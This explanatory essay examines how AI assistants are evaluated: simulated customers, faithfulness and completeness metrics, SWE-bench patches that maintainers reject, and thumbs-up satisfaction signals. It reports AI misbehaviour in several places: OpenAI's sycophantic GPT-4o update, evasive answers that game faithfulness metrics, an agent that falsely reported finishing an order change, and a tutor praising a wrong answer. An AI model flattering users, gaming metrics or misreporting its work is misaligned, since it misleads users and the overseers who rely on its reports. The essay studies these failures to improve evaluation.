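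The simulated customers were easier to serve. A typical one opened with a full name, an email address, an order number and the order date, whereas a person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, people were also more likely to blame the agent, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

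Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behavior, task success and ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on a 50-task trial fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

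Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. But on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

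Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, the researchers measured the gap at each level of difficulty:

E = Σ wᵢ|hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants, E was 15.1 points. It was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated users were a worse substitute for the second group.

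The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If the shop changed its simulator between two releases, it could mistake a difference like that for an improvement in its assistant.

The participants in both studies followed written instructions and had no money or parcel at stake, so their conversations only approximate those of live customers. The success rates also depend on τ-bench's automatic check, and people often disagreed with it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations failing the check had succeeded.

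### Can simulation still rank systems?

A simulator can be useful even if it gets the true success rate wrong. If it makes every version of an assistant look 10 points better, it will still rank them correctly. It can also run thousands of conversations overnight and react to a changed answer, which the user in a recorded conversation can't do.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. It used 909 conversations between people and language models on math tutoring and document writing. The most successful simulators worked from profiles that described a user's background and writing style. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers then used the best simulators to compare 18 assistants.

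A correlation of 0.7 is good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but it is less reassuring for a team choosing between two similar versions. If the simulator's ratings and people's ratings both roughly followed a normal distribution, they would rank about one pair in four in the opposite order.

Ranking also fails when the simulator leaves out the situation where two versions differ. Suppose the shop's new assistant asks for an order number when the customer hasn't given one, while the old assistant guesses which order the customer means. If the simulated customers always begin with the order number, both versions will get the same score. The shop could fix this by telling some simulated customers to withhold the number until the assistant asks, but only if someone already knows that real customers leave it out.

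Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check whether the ranking holds. The shop could compare ten versions in simulation and give the best two to a few dozen people who have never seen the returns page. That is too few people to measure a success rate precisely, but their transcripts will show what they leave out and whether they understand the replies. The shop can then add similar omissions and misunderstandings to its stored cases and simulated customers.

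## Does the metric measure what users complain about?

The shop's LLM judge checks only whether the source text supports the answer's claims (faithfulness), so more realistic conversations won't reveal other kinds of failure.

Suppose a customer writes on Wednesday that her parcel arrived broken and that she flies on Friday. She asks whether she can have a replacement, whether it will come in time, and who pays to return the broken item. The assistant replies that customers can return damaged items within 30 days and that postage is free. Both statements match the shop's help pages. She now knows who pays, but not whether to wait for a replacement or buy the item elsewhere before her flight.

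### How faithfulness works

The usual calculation has three steps and comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a set of metrics for testing retrieval-augmented systems without reference answers.

1. A language model splits the answer into short, separate claims.
2. A language model checks each claim against the retrieved text, explains its reasoning briefly, and gives a verdict of yes or no.
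3. Software divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims:

F = |V| / |S|

Here S is the set of claims in the answer, and V is the set of those that the text supports. The *Faithfulness* page of Ragas' current documentation gives an example. The text says that Einstein was a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The text supports one of the answer's two claims, so the score is 0.5. The reply about the broken parcel also makes two claims, but the help pages support both, so it scores 1.0.

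Current tools use nearly the same method. Ragas keeps the formula but lets teams use a small, free model trained to detect unsupported text for the second step. Databricks offers the Ragas metric in its evaluation software. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes a similar metric called groundedness, which an LLM judge scores from 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3.

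The metric can accurately measure the property it covers. To test Ragas, Es and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write 50 questions about recent Wikipedia pages, then had ChatGPT answer each question with and without the page. In 95% of cases, Ragas gave the higher faithfulness score to the answer that human annotators judged more faithful. That was a fairly easy test, because an answer written without the page is likely to contain several unsupported claims. The result shows that Ragas can detect large differences in faithfulness, but it is much weaker evidence that Ragas can detect a single wrong date in a long reply.

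A faithful answer can also be false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect text. If the shop has started charging for return postage and nobody has updated the help page, the reply still scores 1.0.

### Precision, recall and the missing answers

Faithfulness resembles precision, which in search engine research is the share of returned results that are relevant. Completeness is the share of what the user needed that the answer supplies. It resembles recall, the share of all relevant items that the search returned. Microsoft describes its groundedness and completeness metrics in terms of precision and recall.

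The resemblance is imperfect. If A is the set of claims in the answer, S the claims that the source supports, and N the facts that the user needs, then

faithfulness = |A ∩ S| / |A|

completeness = |A ∩ N| / |N|

In search, precision and recall count the same relevant items, so a search with perfect precision must have found at least one of them. Faithfulness and completeness count different sets, S and N. An answer can therefore consist entirely of supported claims but contain nothing the user needs, which gives it a faithfulness of 1.0 and a completeness of 0.

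Suppose the shop's help pages also say that the shop replaces damaged items and that replacements take two to four working days. The table compares the assistant's reply with two alternatives. A need counts as met in the completeness score only if the information is correct or the source supports it.

| Reply to the customer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|
| You can return damaged items within 30 days, and postage is free | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
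| We'll replace it, it will arrive on Thursday, and return postage is free | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| We'll replace it, but it may not arrive before you fly, and return postage is free | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

The reply that invents a delivery date correctly fails, because its faithfulness score is below the shop's pass mark of 0.7. But the first and third replies get the same score, although only the third has the information the customer needs.

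A system can also raise its faithfulness score by making fewer claims. Deleting an unsupported claim always improves the score, and deleting a supported claim from a perfect answer doesn't lower it as long as one claim remains. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google's set of factuality benchmarks, warns that short, evasive answers can "hack" such metrics. In one of its examples, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The response is only that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. Although the report supports every claim, the user learns almost nothing from the response.

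Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) therefore introduced a separate check for evasion in its benchmark. LLM judges disqualify any response that doesn't sufficiently address the request, and the remaining responses count as accurate only if the document supports all their claims. The judges give a single yes or no for the whole response, which is good for catching empty answers, but they could easily pass a reply like the shop's, which addresses one of the customer's questions.

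Another FACTS benchmark, in which models answer questions using a search engine, shows how much the choice of metric can matter. When only attempted questions were counted, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of 15 models, at 89.7%. But it gave no definite answer to 22.2% of questions, and when Cheng and colleagues counted those too, its accuracy was 69.8%, which put it sixth. A company whose customers could be harmed by a wrong answer might still prefer a cautious model, but it should expect more complaints that the assistant doesn't help.

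### Grading completeness and tone

A team has to decide what each user needed before it can grade completeness. In the FACTS benchmark of questions about images, people listed the relevant facts for each question and marked the essential ones. An LLM judge then checked whether each answer covered the essential facts and whether it contradicted anything known to be true. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 64.7% of its answers compared with 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A team that measured only one of these would have missed the other model's advantage.

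The list of needs should come from the user's message and situation. Microsoft compares an answer with a reference answer that the team supplies. If the shop's staff write that reference by summarizing the returns page, it may omit the replacement and the Friday deadline, and the assistant's reply will then appear complete. Microsoft's own documentation contains a similar omission. An example of the input format pairs a question about the returns policy with two passages, one of which says that gifts qualify only for store credit. The sample answer is fully grounded and gives the 30-day limit, but it omits the rule about gifts, which would annoy a customer returning one.

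An evaluation can instead judge completeness from the question alone. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists a metric in Amazon's cloud evaluation service that measures how well a response answers every question in the prompt. This would catch two of the missing answers about the parcel, because the customer asked for them outright. It might miss information she needed but didn't ask for, such as whether she could have a refund if the replacement would come too late.

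Es and colleagues tried a less direct method, which they called answer relevance. A language model reads the answer and guesses which questions it might be answering. Software then converts these guesses and the real question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and averages their similarity:

AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the real question and qᵢ is one of the n guesses. An incomplete answer should lead to guesses that differ from what the user asked. Ragas matched human judgments of which answer was more relevant in 78% of cases, noticeably less often than for faithfulness. The score also doesn't identify what is missing. One guess generated from the shop's reply might be that the customer had asked about returning a damaged item, which is close enough to her real question for the reply to get a fairly high score.

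A checklist is more useful to the shop. For the parcel case it could have three items:

- The reply says whether the shop will replace the item.
- The reply says whether the replacement will arrive before Friday, or admits that this is uncertain and says what she can do instead.
- The reply says who pays for return postage.

The second item accepts an honest admission of uncertainty. Without that wording, the grader would reward the assistant for inventing a date.

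Tone needs its own grade, because a reply can be correct and complete but still sound indifferent to the broken parcel. AWS has a built-in metric for whether a response's style, formatting and tone suit a professional setting, but the shop's curt reply could score well on it. Teams can also define their own metrics, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock RAG and Model Evaluations now support custom metrics* (2025) gives adherence to a company's brand voice as an example. For the shop, a judge could check whether the reply acknowledges the damage, apologizes for it, and avoids suggesting that the customer was at fault. These questions are easier to answer consistently than "Is the tone good?", though people will still disagree about some replies. AWS also offers human reviewers for subjective qualities such as style.

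One way to test a tone grader is to have someone rewrite twenty replies more warmly without changing any facts. The tone scores should rise, and the scores for faithfulness and completeness should stay about the same. If the completeness scores rise too, the judge is probably scoring answers as more helpful just because they are pleasant.

The shop should keep the three scores separate. If it combined them with weights of 70% for faithfulness, 20% for completeness and 10% for tone, the original reply would get 0.77 and pass even with a zero for tone.

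### Construct validity

This is a problem of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they use a questionnaire and need evidence that its score reflects anxiety and not, say, a willingness to complain. Similarly, the shop can't directly observe "good service" in a stored answer, so it measures faithfulness instead.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave any evidence of construct validity. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks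 used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers recorded whether evidence was present rather than how convincing it was, so the share with good evidence is presumably lower. The review didn't cover companies' private evals, which have no peer reviewers to ask for such evidence.

The review distinguishes several kinds of validity, and three are especially useful for the shop. Content validity means that a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Faithfulness lacks content validity as a measure of service because it leaves out completeness, tone and speed. Predictive validity means that the score predicts later performance. The shop could check whether customers whose answers scored higher were less likely to need further help. Discriminant validity means that the score isn't really measuring something else, which the experiment with rewritten replies tests.

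The review recommends identifying the components of a broad quality and measuring each separately. That is a reason for the shop to keep its current metric and add metrics for completeness and tone. We can't tell from this recommendation whether the three together are enough. The best evidence on that comes from studies that compared automated scores with the judgments of the people who would use the work.

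### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Software is a good comparison because its automated tests are among the most precise graders available. A model tries to fix a reported problem by writing a patch, a set of changes to a project's code. SWE-bench runs the project's tests on the patched code and counts the problem as solved if they pass. In a real project, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the project.

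In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of these two standards. It recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked for faulty tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would reject the others that failed.

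The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline, dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68 so that the reviewers' ordinary inconsistency wouldn't lower a model's score. For example, a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgment than under the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The result hardly changed under a more lenient standard that counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

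Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some had poor code quality, which the tests wouldn't be expected to catch. For example, they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the problem but broke something else. The most serious failures didn't properly fix the reported problem, even though they had passed tests written to check for that.

Tests miss such failures when they check only part of what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the harder SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Others require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject correct work. Experienced engineers reviewed the tasks, and for 9.4% of the benchmark their most common choice of main fault was insufficient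 coverage. OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

METR doesn't interpret the gap it found as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was somewhat artificial, since maintainers looked at old problems without their usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the models. METR also favored the models in some ways, by removing leftover debugging files and telling reviewers to ignore missing tests.

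Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about later models. It compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek V3.2 with DeepSeek R1, on another part of SWE-bench. The newer models each solved 133 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108 and DeepSeek R1 solved 79. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, the paper found no consistent improvement in code quality, running time or memory use.

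That suggests passing more tests doesn't automatically mean better code, but it doesn't show how maintainers would judge current models. Sun and colleagues measured quality with automated analysis tools, which found no difference between most pairs of patches and may overlook things a maintainer would notice. Their instructions also asked only for a fix.

Newer benchmarks have begun to grade more of what maintainers care about. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, keeps the tests and adds criteria written by maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these include correct behavior, clean style and following the project's conventions.

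### When judges can't predict what users dislike

Maintainers of a project share standards they can write down, but users of an assistant may want different things, which makes it harder to find a metric for what they dislike.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* using MyScholarQA, a deep-research system that searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. To adapt the report to the user, a researcher, it infers their interests from a few papers, suggests actions such as adding a section on a particular method, and follows the ones the user approves.

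The team first tested it offline with simulated users and 16 metrics, many of them scored by an LLM judge. It beat the competing systems on three of five measures of report quality. The researchers had checked the metrics they created against their own ratings, and agreement was generally good. For example, the judge agreed with a researcher 86% of the time on whether a report had followed an action.

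They then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. The participants brought their own papers and questions, used the system, and gave 1,044 judgments of its profiles, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied 73% of the time. The remaining judgments revealed nine common problems that the offline metrics had missed. Some profiles took a point from one paper and presented it as true of all the person's work, and some suggested actions would have narrowed the search too much.

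The complaints about reports are the most relevant to a team that relies on a faithfulness metric. When participants disliked how a report had carried out an action, the report was too vague in 38.0% of cases, had the wrong style or format in 25.3%, and ignored part of the request in 22.8%. Only 10.1% of cases involved invented facts, faulty citations or other factual errors. Even a perfect faithfulness metric would have caught few of the other problems, so a team could fix everything it measured and still leave most of the complaints unresolved. The proportions would differ for a weaker system that made more factual errors.

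Balepur and colleagues next tested whether LLM judges could have predicted the dislikes. For each output that a participant disliked, they added two that the same person had liked, one chosen at random and one for its similar style. Four judges predicted whether the participant would like each output. Their input included the same papers and other context that the participant had, a description of the problem to look for, and six examples.

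Two-thirds of the outputs were liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right about 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that, and giving them fewer examples or leaving out the description of the problem didn't help.

The researchers acknowledge that another model or set of instructions might predict dislikes better, and they suggest training a judge on more data from users. Their statistical test was also strict, so it could have missed a modest ability to predict dislikes, and the participants were all computer scientists using one system. But the failure makes sense, because some dislikes depended on things that weren't in the participants' papers. Some people, for instance, complained that a profile said something true about their work that they didn't consider important. A judge can't reliably infer from the text what a person considers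 important, so a team has to ask the user.

### Why narrow metrics are still worth having

Despite these results, replacing faithfulness and automated tests with a single broad question, such as whether the answer is good, would usually make an eval worse. In METR's study, maintainers turned down 32% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, so even experts applying a broad standard are inconsistent. Automated tests give nearly the same result on the same patch every time, and Sun and colleagues point out that this makes results easy to reproduce and to compare between models.

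LLM judges can benefit from narrow questions too. Es and colleagues compared their method, which checks each claim in an answer separately, with asking ChatGPT to rate the answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10. Their method matched people's preferences in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the overall rating. Judges have improved since 2023, but checking claims separately still lets a developer see which claim failed and decide whether the judge was right.

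Failing a narrow metric can also be strong evidence that an output is bad, even when passing is weak evidence that it is good. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected an acceptable patch for only one problem. A developer could reasonably discard most patches that fail and still read the ones that pass. For the shop, a faithfulness score of 0.5 is a good reason to block a reply, but a score of 1.0 doesn't show that the reply is useful.

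Several narrow scores together can help a team find the cause of a bad answer. *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and testing retrieval-augmented systems, combines faithfulness and answer relevance with two scores for the search. Context recall measures whether the search found the necessary information, and context precision measures how much of what it found was relevant. Microsoft similarly advises teams to compare an answer's completeness with how much of the retrieved text it used. If the answer is complete but much of the text went unused, the search is probably returning too many passages.

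In the broken parcel example, completeness was 0.33, so the developers should next check what the search component retrieved. If it retrieved only the returns page, the assistant never received the replacement policy or the delivery times, and the developers should improve the search. If it retrieved all three passages, the assistant left out two of them, and the developers should change its instructions so that it answers every question the customer asks. With only a single rating of "poor", they would have had to check both the search and the instructions.

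## Does it help to measure whether users are satisfied?

If an LLM judge can't reliably predict what users will dislike, developers can ask the users. Most chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some add a short survey. These measure satisfaction, meaning how someone feels about an answer or a conversation, which is only part of the user outcome. The customer with the broken parcel might be delighted by a promise that the replacement will come on Thursday, then unhappy on Friday when she leaves for the airport without it.

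### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it several times through further training. In the main stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The new version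 also reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evals covered math, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Experts inside the company talked to the model to catch problems that automated tests miss. Some of them felt that its behavior was slightly off.
- Safety evals concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
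- A small A/B test showed the new version to live users, who seemed to like it.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. The company weighed good numbers against the unease of a few testers and chose to launch.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and opened an internal chat channel about sycophancy. OpenAI described the warning more vaguely, saying that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing and that some testers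 were more concerned about tone and style.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained publicly about absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

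OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evals and A/B tests, and consider an early trial for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

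### Liking an answer and trusting the assistant

Flattery is hard to recognize in a single answer. Suppose someone describes ten business ideas, two of them good, and the assistant says that each has potential. Every reply is pleasant, and two are right. The user has to see several replies before realizing that the praise doesn't depend on the idea. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, and a side-by-side comparison records which of two replies looks better at that moment. Neither measures whether the user would still trust the assistant after a week.

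People can also prefer advice that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either sided with the narrator or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

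In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But in the live conversations, it left people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The participants answered straight after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether their opinion of the chatbot changed later.

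Ratings from real use suggest that people mark down harmful advice mainly when they notice the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's theory that others were persecuting them, or write every message to their romantic partner. Such conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still held it.

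The study can't show how the same users would have rated a different response. Still, the pattern would explain how a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could encourage the behavior that OpenAI later had to remove.

Short-term ratings don't fully explain the episode, because the update also did well on daily return visits. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have wanted the same thing as the average participant in the A/B test. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to learn whether most people would have tired of it. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, some users complained that the new model was cold.

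OpenAI was therefore doing more than correcting a wrong estimate of what users liked. Its published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy. Users may be happy when a model breaks that rule, so a satisfaction score can't show whether the model follows it. An A/B test has a further weakness because it only compares two versions. If both flatter users, the difference between them may look small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the restored version too sycophantic as well.

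### Who presses the button

Few users leave ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users leave feedback such as a thumbs-up. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined data from a tool for software developers, who rated only 0.6% of interactions because they had little reason to interrupt their work.

A low response rate would matter less if the people who responded were typical. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds it easy to see why a frustrated person clicks thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If s is the share of satisfied users, a is the share of them who click thumbs-up, and b is the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down, the approval rate that a team sees is

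A = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations satisfy the customer. If 1% of those customers click thumbs-up and 5% of the other 1,000 click thumbs-down, the shop gets 90 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, for an approval rate of 64%. The developers then add a closing line that asks for feedback, which doubles the positive ratings to 180 and leaves the negative ones at 50. Approval rises to 78%, although the assistant is no more helpful than before.

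An A/B test doesn't remove this problem, because the closing line appears in only one version and changes who responds. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. The shop could avoid much of the distortion by asking a random sample of customers the same survey question in both versions and following up with those who don't answer.

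### Satisfaction and task success in GAUGE

Success in customer service is easier to check than the quality of a business idea, because software can look up whether an order has changed. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) uses such checks to compare user satisfaction with task success. The researchers, who work at Amazon, collected about 3,700 conversations by testing 25 configurations of models from six providers on τ²-bench. Like its predecessor, τ-bench, it simulates customers and automatically checks whether the agent completed the task.

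In a separate sample of 150 conversations, three people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded. The panel was satisfied with 40 of the conversations, meaning a rating of at least 5, and the agent had failed in 23 of those:

P(failure | satisfied) = 23/40 = 57.5%

P(failure) = 86/150 = 57.3%

A satisfied rating therefore gave no indication that the agent had done its job. With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 42% to 73%, so this comparison alone could have missed a modest relationship. But the correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations was slightly negative, at −0.15. The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better.

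In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change every pending T-shirt order to a small purple V-neck. The agent was polite, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes, but it had left one pending order unchanged. The panel could not have detected the error from the text they saw, and they gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

The researchers also weakened an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by restricting settings such as the length of its replies and the number of steps it could take, without changing its instructions or tools. Its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but the panel's satisfaction, averaged over the versions in each group, fell only from about 3.8 to 3.3 out of 7.

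The panel did notice some kinds of damage. Three of the four weakest versions had strict limits on reply length, which can cut off a message partway through, and their average ratings were between 2.7 and 3.1. The fourth, which had to stop after a few steps, completed none of its tasks but scored 4.6, higher than any undamaged version. Each of its messages could be good even though the conversation ended before the agent did anything. Each version's rating came from only a few conversations, so the exact differences aren't reliable.

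### A grader that sees the work

Bodhwani and colleagues compared two LLM judges on the full set of conversations. One received only the visible messages and rated how the conversation would feel to an ordinary shopper. The other also received the customer's task and the agent's tool calls, and its instructions emphasized following company policy and resolving the problem. Agents failed in 40.2% of conversations overall, 32.7% of those the first judge rated satisfactory, and 20.0% of those the second judge rated satisfactory.

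The better-informed judge was clearly more useful, but the reason is uncertain because it had more evidence and also answered a different question. A shop that gave its judge the tool calls but still asked only whether the customer would be pleased might gain much less.

The advantage was also smaller on the 150 conversations that people had rated, where agents failed in 47.6% of the conversations that the better-informed judge accepted, compared with 57.3% overall. This sample included the deliberately weakened agents, so it contained more failures. In the T-shirt example, the judge had information showing that one of the 13 necessary tool calls was wrong or missing, but still gave the agent full marks. Checking the order database directly would have revealed the mistake.

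The same judge did well at comparing agents when the differences were large. Its ranking of the 25 configurations had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by success. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Two consecutive versions of the shop's assistant will often be that close.

GAUGE doesn't show that real customers' satisfaction is unrelated to whether they get what they need. Its customers were simulated, and the people on the panel were observers with no order at stake. The researchers told the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", which meant ignoring part of what the researchers then compared with the ratings. A real customer can also open a parcel and find the wrong shirt, which the panel couldn't do. The automatic check may be wrong too, since people who played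 the customer in the earlier τ-bench study often disagreed with its results.

A smaller comparison used math tutoring conversations rated by people. Of the 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 had a wrong result. In one of these, the student had to count the passes made when 11 players each passed a ball to every other player three times. The tutor accepted 165 instead of the correct 330 and congratulated the student, who rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Students who need a tutor often can't tell when it is wrong, and many users ask an assistant about things they can't check. High ratings therefore don't guarantee correct answers, though 31 conversations are too few to establish how often highly rated ones are wrong.

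Satisfaction also depended on the customer's personality. The researchers gave their simulated customers six personalities, including cooperative, impatient, anxious and skeptical ones. The agent had the same 38% success rate with anxious and skeptical customers, but an LLM judge's satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. If the shop's score drops in December, the assistant may have become worse, or more customers may be in a hurry.

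### What people do next

Every user's behavior also provides evidence of whether they are satisfied, but it is hard to interpret because satisfied and dissatisfied people often do the same thing.

| What the shop sees | If the assistant helped | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The customer stops replying | The answer was enough | The customer gave up or phoned the shop |
| The customer asks again in other words | A good answer raised a related question | The answer missed the point |
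| The conversation is long | The problem had several parts | The assistant kept repeating itself |
| The customer returns the next day | There is a new order to ask about | The old problem is still there |

A missing signal is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback* points out that someone can be happy with an answer and have no reason to copy it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* recorded mouse and eye movements while people read responses, and found that the movements varied widely and depended strongly on response length. A team that treated long reading time as interest would probably reward long answers.

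Follow-up messages are more informative, because users sometimes say what went wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Training a model on the content of the feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. *Reading Between the Lines* uses the sentiment in developers' follow-up messages mainly to find conversations worth investigating. This is sensible because a person can then read the conversation and see whether "no, the other one" corrected the assistant or continued the task.

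Companies are especially tempted to measure return visits, because they are easy to count and good for business. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares most about whether people leave having done what they came for, but also tracks whether they return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The April 2025 update shows one problem with that reasoning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe another. In a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but either way a high return rate doesn't show that people are doing well. In the shop's case, a customer who had to come back three times about one parcel would raise the return rate, even though the service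 had failed them.

What users do with a model's output can be better evidence of whether it worked than a thumbs-up. Cursor, for example, checks whether the code that its model Composer writes stays in the user's project. Developers usually remove code that doesn't work, although they may keep a fault they haven't noticed. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the model on signals like this from live use. In an A/B test, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

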